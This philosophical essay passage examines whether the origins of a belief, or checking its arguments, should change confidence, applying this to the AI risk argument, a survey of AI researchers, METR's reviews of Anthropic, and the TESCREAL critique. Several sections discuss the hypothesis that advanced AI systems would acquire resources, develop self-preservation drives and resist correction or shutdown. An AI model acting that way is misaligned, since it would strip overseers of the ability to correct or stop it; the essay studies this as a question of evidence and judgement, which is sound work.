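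How much to revise depends on the probabilities. Suppose the data would convince an unprimed reader 90 per cent of the time if pet therapy worked and 10 per cent of the time if it did not, while a primed reader would be convinced either way. A reader who started at even odds and finds the data convincing should be 90 per cent confident that pet therapy works if she knows she saw the ordinary video. If she was equally likely to have seen either video, Bayes' theorem gives about 63 per cent.

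Vavova rejects a more demanding principle, which would require people to revise a belief unless they have good independent reason to think they are not mistaken. The principle is appealing because it seems careless to keep a belief merely because nobody has produced evidence against it, but it leads to general scepticism. Nobody has independent proof that she is not a brain in a vat, since any evidence she might offer would be part of what is in doubt. The principle also treats a bare possibility of error the same as a probable one, so it cannot distinguish the experimenter from the subject. White had noticed the sceptical threat and concluded that people must sometimes be allowed to endorse their own reasoning from within. Vavova thinks we can avoid both scepticism and this concession by requiring revision only where there is a positive reason to suspect error.

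On Vavova's account, Cohen probably should have been less confident. Even after studying at Oxford, he thought that Oxford and Harvard were equally good at training philosophers. If there is a fact of the matter about the analytic/synthetic distinction, one group of students had gone wrong, and by his own estimate it could as easily have been his. The case would have been different if he had reason to think that Harvard students were more likely to be swayed by a teacher's charisma. Vavova imagines, without claiming it was so, that Quine was extremely charismatic and that A. J. Ayer, his Oxford counterpart, was a total bore.

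Vavova acknowledges that the principle needs a fuller account of what counts as independent. She also considers a version of Cohen whose every other belief rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set the distinction aside, he would have nothing left with which to judge whether he was likely to be wrong, so he would not have to revise his belief in it. Vavova thinks this is the right result. But it seems to imply that the more completely people have built their outlook on a belief, the less they have to revise it when they learn about its origins, which is uncomfortable when the belief is an ideology.

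### Genealogical luck

Suppose someone keeps a belief after learning that she would have believed otherwise elsewhere. If she thinks that she knows the truth and that people with a different background do not, she must also think that she was lucky in her background. Srinivasan calls this genealogical luck.

It is often reasonable to claim that we were lucky in when or where we formed our beliefs. William Paley, who believed that nature showed signs of intelligent design, died four years before Darwin was born. We are lucky to have come later, and we can defend this without assuming that we are right, because we can be confident that Paley would have changed his mind if he had seen the evidence for evolution. Srinivasan contrasts this with her disagreement with a sincere Catholic theologian about whether homosexuality is permissible. She has little reason to think she could persuade him by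 argument alone. If someone asks why she is the lucky one, she can only say that homosexuality is permissible, which is the point in dispute.

Srinivasan believes she knows that she is lucky in her feminist commitments, and she does not think this circularity prevents her from saying so. Vavova is stricter, and would not let Cohen rely on the soundness of the analytic/synthetic distinction to show that Oxford was a good place to learn about it. The two views might be compatible if Srinivasan has no independent reason to suspect that she is wrong. But she comes close to supplying one when she describes an opponent as equally informed, sincere and diligent. She could reply that she has evidence he lacks, such as knowing of particular homosexual relationships that are valuable.

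Even on Srinivasan's view, the reassurance works only for someone who still holds the belief, because a person who has lost confidence in it cannot use it as a premise to show that she was lucky to acquire it. Srinivasan also thinks it matters who claims to have been lucky. People have excused dominating others by claiming that their own culture is specially placed to see the truth. She finds it much less troubling when Black women say that their subjugation lets them see things about society that others miss.

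### Meeting the AI risk argument in different places

Many people first met the AI risk argument through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or on rationalist forums, where people discuss how to reason better. Others trained where people mocked it. A programmer might believe the argument after finding it on a forum a friend recommended, while a doctoral student in machine learning might dismiss it, as his supervisor does. Both might have thought the opposite if they had swapped places.

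Under Vavova's principle, that fact alone does not require either of them to change their mind. Each has to set aside the four premises and the evidence for them, and ask whether there is reason to think that the community they learned in misleads people on questions like this one. The programmer might ask whether people on the forum gain status by agreeing, whether doubters tend to leave, and whether most members got their views from a few admired writers. The student might ask whether he would have lost his supervisor's respect by taking the argument seriously, whether anyone stated it properly before laughing at it, and whether his colleagues expect to earn their living by building the systems in question. Sociologists of knowledge look for pressures like these behind beliefs of every kind.

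If both find good reason for suspicion, both should be less confident in their views, so the programmer should worry less about AI and the student should worry more. A critic who asks these questions only about the forum has no grounds for assuming that people would reach the student's view without any influence.

Schoenfield's point about beliefs formed later in life also applies to both the programmer and the student. If the programmer had always distrusted long-range forecasts, she should ask why she made an exception for this one. If the student readily accepts theoretical arguments in his own subject about systems nobody has built yet, he should ask why he rejects an argument about power-seeking for being theoretical.

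One of them may also be more like Paley than like Cohen. The students at Oxford and Harvard knew the same arguments. But if the doctoral student has never heard the argument for the third premise, that systems with unintended goals would tend to acquire resources and resist correction, then the programmer has an advantage she can point to without assuming the argument is sound.

### What AI experts know about AI safety

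*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) gives some evidence on how common this is. It reports a survey of 111 people with experience in AI. Field sent the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10 per cent replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers.

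Field asked them how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". He also asked when people should build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists. Respondents then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the results for five of the statements.

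| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
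| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers fell into two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People in the first cluster tended to think that future AIs would be tools, that we could turn them off, and that the risks were overstated, and they wanted to build general intelligence sooner. People in the second expected drives for self-preservation to emerge and thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

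Many people do not fit neatly into either cluster. Since 77 per cent thought that researchers should be concerned and 43 per cent thought that the risks were overstated, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Safety researchers differed from the others much less about self-preservation, the statement closest to the third premise, than about whether we can turn AIs off. This suggests that much of the disagreement is about whether people could stop a badly behaved system, but the survey included at most about ten safety researchers, so their averages could easily be misleading.

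Many respondents did not know the safety literature. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the technical name for the idea behind the third premise, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that the risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The gap was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that become more capable than people. Among respondents familiar with it, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

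Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises. If so, the sceptics would be like Paley. Another possible explanation is that people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject. Suppose 40 out of 100 researchers are worried about AI, and that half of the worried ones read the safety literature but only a tenth of the others do. Then, even if reading changes nobody's mind, 20 of the 26 readers (77 per cent) are worried, compared with 20 of the 74 non-readers (27 per cent).

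A community can also teach its members a vocabulary and a set of opinions together. People who can explain transubstantiation are probably more likely than others to believe in it, but this tells us little about whether the doctrine is true. Cohen considered defending his own position in a similar way, by arguing that people see a deeper case for a view where others hold it. He decided this didn't help, because someone at Harvard would have seen an equally deep case for the other side. Sceptics could use Field's survey in the same way Field does, since the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts.

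Ninety per cent of the people invited did not answer, and Field acknowledges that researchers interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study, so they had probably learned the concepts and discussed the risks in the same place.

Field did run one test that separates learning from selection. The survey software randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts to read, and respondents then rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about the dangers of AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not discuss existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the differences were too small to show that the reading had an effect. This counts a little against the idea that sceptics simply need to hear the argument.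 But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so each text had roughly 20 readers, and less than five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing a field. It would be more informative to pay sceptical researchers to spend a few months on the safety literature, and worried ones to spend as long on the machine learning they know least about, and see who changed their minds.

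## Whether checking an argument makes its source irrelevant

Suppose one of those sceptical researchers does spend a few months reading the safety literature and works through the AI risk argument step by step. It may seem that she no longer needs to care who came up with the argument, who paid them, or where she first heard it.

The best-known defence of this idea is *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In the essay, Arthur hears a surprising claim about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and an equally surprising one from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. Arthur thinks Barry's claim 90 per cent likely and Charles's 10 per cent, which seems reasonable. Then both give him full technical cases, with references, which Arthur knows enough to follow and finds equally good.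 Barry's claim now has at best a minor advantage.

We still want to hear the arguments for a claim when we know how expert the speaker is, but the speaker's expertise hardly matters once we fully know the arguments. If Arthur has heard an excellent explanation of a claim about physics from David and a feeble one from Ernie, he learns little by finding out that both are physicists, or that both are clowns.

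### The sprinkler and the sidewalk

Yudkowsky explains the difference with a garden sprinkler that runs for ten minutes at a time. The sidewalk is slippery from one minute after the sprinkler starts until just after it stops, so if you know the sprinkler is on, the chance that the sidewalk is slippery is 90 per cent. The sprinkler is on for 10 per cent of the night, so if you know only that it is night, the chance is 9 per cent. If you know both, the chance is still 90 per cent, because the time of day is useful only as a clue to whether the sprinkler is on.

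This is screening off, in which one piece of evidence makes another uninformative. The philosopher Brian Weatherson traces the idea to Reichenbach, who also drew the distinction between discovery and justification. As Weatherson (2009) defines it in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, C screens off B as evidence for A if two things are true:

P(A | B) > P(A)

P(A | B, C) = P(A | C)

B is evidence for A when you know nothing else, but it adds no support once you know C. In Weatherson's example, a detective dusts for a suspect's fingerprints because they would show that she was at the scene. If he already knows she was there at the time of the crime, finding her fingerprints gives him no further reason to think she did it.

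Yudkowsky thinks that truth, argument and expert belief form a chain like night, sprinkler and sidewalk. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts come to believe it because they meet those arguments. When you hear that an expert believes something, you infer that there are good arguments for it, even if you don't know what they are, and from this you infer that it is probably true. If you have the arguments in front of you, you don't need the expert's belief as a clue to them:

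P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Yudkowsky was writing about people who inspire trust, but the same reasoning would apply to people who inspire suspicion. If it holds for the AI risk argument, someone who has checked the four premises can disregard the funders and the transhumanists. Yudkowsky has an interest in that conclusion, since he is one of the people whose ideas the critics want to discredit. By his own principle this interest shouldn't matter, and in the sprinkler example he is right, because anyone can redo the calculation.

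### What checking does to the numbers

Suppose a reader gives a claim a probability of 0.2 before she hears any argument for it. If the claim is true, any source defending it will produce a convincing argument 90 per cent of the time. If it is false, a careful source will still do so 30 per cent of the time, and a motivated source, who wants people to believe the claim, 60 per cent of the time. By Bayes' theorem, if she hears a convincing argument from the careful source, her probability for the claim should rise to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or 0.43.

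She then checks the argument by following up the references and redoing the sums. Suppose that every good argument passes her check, and that only 5 per cent of false claims, whichever source they come from, still have a convincing argument afterwards.

| Source of the argument | Chance of a convincing argument if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Reader's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
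| Careful, unchecked | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Motivated, unchecked | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Either, checked | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.82 |

Before she checks the argument, she has reason to ask about its source, because the answer moves her confidence from 0.43 to 0.27. Afterwards the source makes no difference, but only because her checking lets through the same 5 per cent of false claims from both sources. If a motivated source is better at hiding mistakes from her, so that 20 per cent of its false claims get through, her confidence should be 0.53 for the motivated source and 0.82 for the careful one. So a defender of AI safety who says "just look at the arguments" assumes that readers can catch a motivated author's mistakes as easily as anyone else's.

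### Whether a judgement replaces the evidence for it

Weatherson discusses a principle that is close to the reverse of Yudkowsky's. Suppose a woman judges from some evidence that a claim is true. If she is generally rational, her judgement also seems to be evidence for the claim, and other people might reasonably treat it that way. But for her to count both looks like double counting, since she made the judgement only because of the evidence. One answer is that the judgement replaces the evidence, just as knowing that a suspect was at the scene replaces the fingerprints that showed it. Weatherson calls this principle "Judgments Screen Evidence".

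If the principle were true, it would help the genealogical critic. Someone who had worked through the AI risk argument would have only one piece of evidence for it, that a person like her found it convincing. The critic could then point out that people who learned to think on the same forums as she did find such arguments convincing whether or not they are sound, and she would have no other evidence to cite.

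Weatherson thinks the principle is false, partly because of the case of Helen, a doctor who has been on duty for 12 hours. Doctors at that stage of a shift are typically too cautious. Helen happens to be immune to this, though she has no reason to think so. She concludes that a patient probably needs a certain drug, but that she should run tests first, because on some realistic explanations of his symptoms the drug would harm him. If only her judgement counted, she ought to correct it for the usual bias, become more confident, and prescribe the drug without the tests. Weatherson calls this a horrible breach of good medical practice. The symptoms that might mean the drug is harmful are still there, even if tired doctors are generally too cautious.

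Weatherson's other main reason is a regress. If the woman's judgement replaces her original evidence, she will presumably make a new judgement based on the first. By the same principle, the second judgement replaces the first, a third replaces the second, and so on until she has no evidence left. She could say that the replacing stops after one step, but Weatherson sees no reason to stop there rather than at her original evidence. In *Normative Externalism* (2019), he concludes that earlier philosophers had the principle backwards, and that the reasons for a judgement screen off the judgement. This is Yudkowsky's view, applied to one's own opinions as well as to an expert's.

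In a review of Weatherson's *Normative Externalism*, Russell (2020) accepts that judgements need not screen off evidence, but denies that this protects the person judging from evidence that they are unreliable. He discusses Weatherson's example of Milica, whose reliable friend Danail tells her that he saw someone they know at the mall. She then learns that she has taken a drug that makes most people very bad at handling testimony. Weatherson thinks she can keep her belief, because Danail's testimony is still as good as before. Russell replies that you can't trust the output of a process you know is unreliable, even if its inputs are good.

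Russell seems right about this, and the woman adding up a restaurant bill after four glasses of wine is in the same position. A reader who checks an argument relies on herself instead of its author. The 5 per cent in the example depends on how well she catches mistakes, and it should be higher if she is tired, out of her depth or eager to agree. If she learned to assess arguments about AI from the people who wrote them, she may miss the same mistakes they did.

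### Arguments that need an expert to judge them

Yudkowsky acknowledges that in practice we can never stop relying on authority completely. Few arguments reduce to pure mathematics, and a reader may be unable to judge a step without the author's thirty years of experience. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability if it came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes rather than from himself, because Jaynes had fifty more years of experience. But when he found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, the algebra was enough to settle the matter. In a comment below the essay, he offers global warming as a case where his advice fails. He says there are so many relevant observations that someone who tries to check them alone will do even worse than someone who tries to work out which authority to trust.

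People are also bad at knowing when they lack the knowledge to judge an argument. Another commenter, writing seventeen years later, had listened to many popular cranks and thought they usually beat experts in debate. They have more practice, and they are good at pointing out apparent flaws to an audience that wrongly believes it can follow the details. One real flaw can ruin an argument, and someone who checks only part of it may miss that flaw, so checking may help least against the most persuasive sources.

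A review by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, illustrates what an expert can add. It examined what the AI company Anthropic wrote in its February risk report about the danger of AI automating AI research, and METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's case was a survey about how people were using its model, and METR objected to the sample size, the wording of the questions and the framing. An attentive outsider might have made those objections, but METR also knew from its own earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind, which few outsiders would have known.

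### Reasons that nobody states

The economist Robin Hanson made a different objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He pointed out that people rarely give full technical cases to an audience that can understand them, and that the arguments they do give are often only a small part of what persuaded them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people generally trust authority too much when they could partly assess the arguments themselves.

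If Hanson is right, some of what persuades an expert never reaches the reader, so her belief is still informative after the reader has checked everything she wrote. That belief might be evidence for or against the claim. Her unstated reasons could be good ones, such as unpublished data or long familiarity with the subject, or she might believe the claim because all her friends do. It is sensible to want to know which kind of reason she had, and a critic who investigates where a belief came from is often trying to find that out.

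METR's study of Anthropic is a recent example in which the unstated reasons are probably good. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at the company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Readers can examine the public part of the case for these estimates, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up its competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads METR as implying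 that it has a stronger argument than the one it could make in public.

Muñoz (2018) compares two cases in *Defeaters and Disqualifiers*. In the first, Alice tells you that Bob said something, then shows you his letter. If she was only passing on what Bob wrote, you no longer need her word for it. In the second, you read in the *Times* that the Associated Press has reported something, then read the agency's report yourself. The *Times* probably vetted the story in a way you have not, so its decision to print the story is still some evidence for it. Muñoz adds that in real life this is mostly a matter of degree, since you might, for example, have misread Bob's letter.

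News coverage of METR's work is often like Alice's report. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of METR's research, and someone who has read the research can ignore both outlets. METR's opinion of Anthropic is more like the *Times* story, because METR's staff saw internal data that the public can't see. That makes it reasonable to believe METR somewhat more than its published argument alone would justify, and also to ask who pays METR. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that, by METR's account, it took no money from Anthropic for this work, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

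### Arguments that someone selected

A reader learns less from checking an argument if someone selected it from several. Suppose a motivated source writes ten arguments for a false claim, and each has a 5 per cent chance of surviving the reader's check. If the chances are independent, at least one will survive about 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the claim were true, at least one would almost certainly survive. So if the source publishes only the best of the ten and the reader finds nothing wrong with it, her confidence in the claim should be about 0.38. If she doesn't know about the other nine, she will think it should be 0.82. People distrust industry-funded research partly for this reason, even when they can find no fault with any one study.

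Sempere's worry about which arguments people discover and pass on doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. It would apply equally to companies searching hard for reassurance.

Selection can also happen within a single document. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, before the model's release. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic was able to review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. Most of the evidence also came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of its staff. METR ran a small number of its own tests over ten business days. A reader could verify every sentence in the summary and still not know whether a different set of sentences would have left a different impression. METR deserves credit for explaining this at the top of the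 page, which lets readers decide how much to discount the rest.

### Counterevidence that someone left out

Yudkowsky thinks that a good authority is more likely to know about any evidence on the other side, and that a reader cannot make up for an author's ignorance of it by studying the evidence the author did consider. This is perhaps the most serious limit on screening off, because reading an argument carefully can reveal a bad step but not a missing fact.

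Anthropic's August risk report shows how a missing fact can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company publicly said AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence may well have been accurate, but checking it would not have revealed how close the estimate was to two.

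Critics of AI safety often suspect companies of exaggerating how powerful their products are. In this case, though, the public version made the effect of AI look smaller than the private version did. A company that has promised to take precautions when its systems pass a threshold also has a reason to find that they haven't. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An AI company's interests can push it to exaggerate or to understate, so it isn't enough to know that a source has interests. You also need some idea of which way they push on the particular claim.

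### How far an outsider can check the four premises

An outsider here means an educated person who has some time and can use the public models, but cannot see a company's internal data. She can check some parts of the AI risk argument much better than others.

She can best check the claim that people will probably build AI systems far more capable than themselves. She can give the models problems whose answers she can verify and compare her results with public measurements. METR, for instance, gives models a large set of tasks that people have also done, and rates each task by how long people took. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's summary helps explain why. The new version of the task set includes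 tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and the time they would take is an estimate. It also includes more open-ended tasks, whose results somebody has to judge. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled also depends partly on judgement. Bot Mutiny gives METR's central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. All of these are above 1, so an outsider can be fairly confident that progress has sped up without trusting METR's choice among them. She does have to trust METR for the 80 per cent share that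 it attributes to AI, and for its finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, since Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they reached their conclusion because they wanted to.

A reader can verify for herself that AI is improving quickly at tasks with checkable answers. How soon this will carry over to work such as choosing a research direction is still a matter of judgement, so she should consider who is making that judgement.

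The claim that nobody has a reliable method for making such systems pursue the intended goals can only partly be checked. A researcher can repeat the experiment in which an agent learned to go to the coin's usual place instead of to the coin, and if the result is the same, it doesn't matter who ran it first. One clear failure shows that a method is unreliable. But an outsider can't confirm that no laboratory has a better method, so she has to rely on people who know the field. Fortunately, they include critics who would gain from exposing a false solution and companies eager to advertise a real one.

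A reader may be able to check only weakly the claim that systems with unintended goals would tend to acquire resources and resist correction, even though the argument for it is only a few sentences long and it looks like the easiest claim to check. If she finds the step from "this would be useful" to "the system would try to get it" obvious, she may just be reporting her intuition. She can check the laboratory evidence better, since anyone can see that the models were instructed to achieve a goal at all costs. But to judge how much to discount the results for that, she would have to know how training shapes what models do without such an instruction, and the specialists disagree about that.

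The claim that people might fail to stop such systems in time is also mostly a judgement. An outsider can check a few of the facts behind it, such as that companies sometimes keep their most important evidence from the public. But whether anyone would notice a dangerous system and act soon enough is a forecast about companies, governments and machines that do not exist yet. Yudkowsky deferred a little to Jaynes because Jaynes had spent decades working on problems where he could find out that he was wrong. Nobody has that kind of experience with systems far more capable than people. An AI researcher who is certain that we could always switch such a system off, or certain that we could not, is offering an opinion that no one has been able to test, so it is fair to ask who they work for and who they learned it from.

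## Whether ideas are tainted by the people who hold them

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who identified as a longtermist until about 2019, ask where the people now building and worrying about advanced AI got their ideas. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that much of the motivation for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning a system that could do almost any task, comes from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century.

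Torres describes the seven movements behind the acronym TESCREAL in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Transhumanism is central, and the next three are variations on it. Extropianism was the organised transhumanist movement of the late 1980s and early 1990s, singularitarians expect technology to start advancing faster than anyone can comprehend, and cosmists hope that people will merge with machines. Rationalism grew up around LessWrong, a website that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The last two are effective altruism and longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

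*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarises the four reasons Gebru and Torres give for treating the seven movements as one bundle. The movements have a common ancestry, since twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and many people belong to more than one of them. They expect technology to bring either utopia or apocalypse. The eugenicists' prejudices are still common among their members. The movements also have great influence, partly because billionaires have given them tens of billions of dollars.

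The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The seven movements descend from eugenics and share members.
2. They therefore share an outlook, which includes the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes.
3. That outlook motivates much of the effort to build AGI.
4. As a result, the effort produces systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps companies to evade accountability.
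5. Researchers should therefore build systems for defined tasks instead.

Gebru and Torres also have an argument for the last step that doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. They say nobody can design appropriate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, so such a system is bound to be unsafe. Someone who accepts the AI risk argument might well agree, since one of its premises is that nobody has a reliable method for making very capable systems pursue the intended goals.

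People who object to the historical part of the critique usually call it guilt by association. That phrase covers four different inferences: that an idea is false because a bad person holds it, that movements with a shared history share premises, that a person's record is a reason to trust their word less, and that a movement that has done harm is likely to do more. Only the first is nearly always a mistake.

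### From a bad proponent to a false idea

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog parodies this inference. Suppose someone invents an ideology called "Demotism", or rule in the name of the people, that includes democracy, fascism and communism, then argues that we should not risk democracy because Demotism has killed a great many people. In *Against TESCREALISM*, Bentham's Bulldog also asks whether he would be a eugenicist if his great-great-grandfather had been one, and whether we should throw out everything the philosopher John Rawls wrote because Rawls supported eugenics.

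This seems right, though incomplete. Eugenicists also helped found modern statistics, and nobody thinks this makes the methods wrong. The inference would work only if the people who held an idea were as reliably wrong as Klement's contrary teenager, and no one has shown that transhumanists are that reliably wrong about machines.

Gebru and Torres do not need the inference, because their conclusions are about motives and harms. But it is an easy one to make. Bentham's Bulldog quotes a Washington Spectator article in which Dave Troy says that fears of machine superintelligence originate in science fiction and reports a suggestion that they mirror ideas in race science. Neither point is a reason to think the fears are mistaken. Troy also says there is no empirical evidence for them, which would be a good reason if it were true.

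### From a shared history to shared premises

People who learned from each other often take the same things for granted. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan thinks the acronym is most useful when it reveals such assumptions. Someone explaining American politics to a medieval peasant would do well to start with what Republicans and Democrats agree on, such as choosing leaders by voting. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about whether AI will kill everyone, but both assume that human minds are not special, that the future will soon get very strange, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars.

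A shared history is a reason to look for a shared premise, but it is weak evidence on its own, and it gets weaker as the number of steps between two movements grows. Suppose each movement has an 80 per cent chance of passing a given assumption to its successor, and five steps separate the eugenicists from people who now worry about AI. Without other information, the chance that the assumption survived all five steps is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). A critic can read what those people write to see whether the assumption is there, and after that the history adds little evidence.

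She also has to show that the conclusion needs the assumption. The AI risk argument does rely on something like the idea that human minds are not special, because it says that people will probably build systems far more capable than themselves. It does not mention colonising space, and a person who finds that prospect repellent can still object to a machine killing her. The argument also does not require anyone to count trillions of future people. Counting them would matter if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, but Brennan points out that people who worry about AI generally expect it to arrive before 2100 and think the danger is substantial.

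The term "existential risk" is a more promising case for a genealogical argument. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba 2025), a critical overview of speculation about AI posted online in February 2026, examines Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, which counts failing to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Grba points out that this puts a sustainable and fair society that never makes major technological progress in the same category as one destroyed by nuclear war. Few people outside transhumanism would group the two together. Someone might accept that AI could kill everyone and conclude that reducing existential risk should come first, without noticing that she has also accepted a view about what humanity is for. Knowing the term's history would help her notice.

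Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as if they held them all, although many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Torres's own definitions support this objection. Early in the Truthdig article, a "TESCREAList" is someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later it is anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies. An effective altruist who is also a longtermist meets the second definition but might reject the other five views. Gebru and Torres could reply that they are describing what drives a movement, and Jaiswal reports that they acknowledge that not everyone who works on AGI subscribes to these worldviews. That is a reasonable defence of the claim about the movement, but it means that nobody can infer from the claim what a particular person believes.

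The bundle also includes people who disagree about the danger. Torres places in it both Yudkowsky, who thinks that AGI built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone, and Andreessen, who thinks doom very unlikely. If the same ancestry produces both opinions, it doesn't explain why anyone holds one instead of the other. It might give us a reason to pay less attention to the whole dispute, but it can't give us a reason to side with Andreessen.

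James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, think the attack on TESCREAL works like a conspiracy theory. They say the critics link advocates of these ideas to eugenics and right-wing politics but leave out each philosophy's progressive wing. They were still making this argument in 2025 on the Bungacast podcast, in *Are We Living in Fast Times*.

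The comparison is partly unfair. Conspiracy theories usually involve a secret plan, and Gebru and Torres do not need one. Many of the links they rely on are public. Jaan Tallinn, for example, invested early in DeepMind and co-founded two organisations concerned with existential risk. But Hughes and Sennesh are right that links are too easy to find. Seven movements make 21 pairs, and if they recruit from the same universities and companies, most pairs will have members in common. Bentham's Bulldog says 72 per cent of effective altruists are on the left or centre-left, so counting shared members would link them to the Democratic Party as well. The critics would need to show more overlap than we would expect among any movements popular with the same sort of people.

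Intellectual ancestors are easy to find for the critics' ideas too. *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces their complaints about utopias and apocalypses to theological debates of the early and mid twentieth century. These origins no more refute the complaints than a link to eugenics refutes the AI risk argument.

### Attitudes that persist

The critics' best answer is that the attitudes persist today. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, says that racism, classism, ableism and the other prejudices that animated eugenicists "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". Torres's *Longtermism and Eugenics*, in Truthdig, makes both the historical claim and the present-day one, but only the historical claim is about where the ideas came from.

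Torres gives most of the evidence in *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, published in Truthdig. In 2002, Bostrom's list of existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children than others. He and his colleague Anders Sandberg returned to the link between IQ and fertility in 2017. Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu drew on *The Bell Curve*, the 1994 book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, for data linking IQ to poverty and crime. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom many rationalists and effective altruists admire, argued that dysgenic trends are real but too slow to be disastrous.

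This is a better argument than the argument from descent, because it is about what people have written this century. It would be just as strong if transhumanism had no connection with Julian Huxley, the biologist who promoted it and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. It also avoids Bentham's Bulldog's objection to judging ideas by their origins, but not his complaint that lumping seven movements together lets critics blame all of them for what a few members think.

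But a list of examples does not show that these views are widespread. Torres says that some effective altruists and longtermists do not hold them, and claims only that some of the most respected people in the movement express, promote or tolerate them. To show more, we would need something like a survey with a comparison group. Most of the people on Torres's list are writers and philosophers, but Gebru and Torres's conclusion is about the people who build AGI, and an engineer at a company building it may never have heard of dysgenics.

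The word "eugenics" is also ambiguous. Philosophers use "liberal eugenics" for the view that parents should be free to choose or improve their children's genes, and Torres is right that transhumanism is eugenics in that sense. But most people hear the word and think of governments sterilising people by force. A critic who shows that transhumanism is eugenics in the first sense still has to argue that it is bad, especially to the many people who support genetic screening of embryos.

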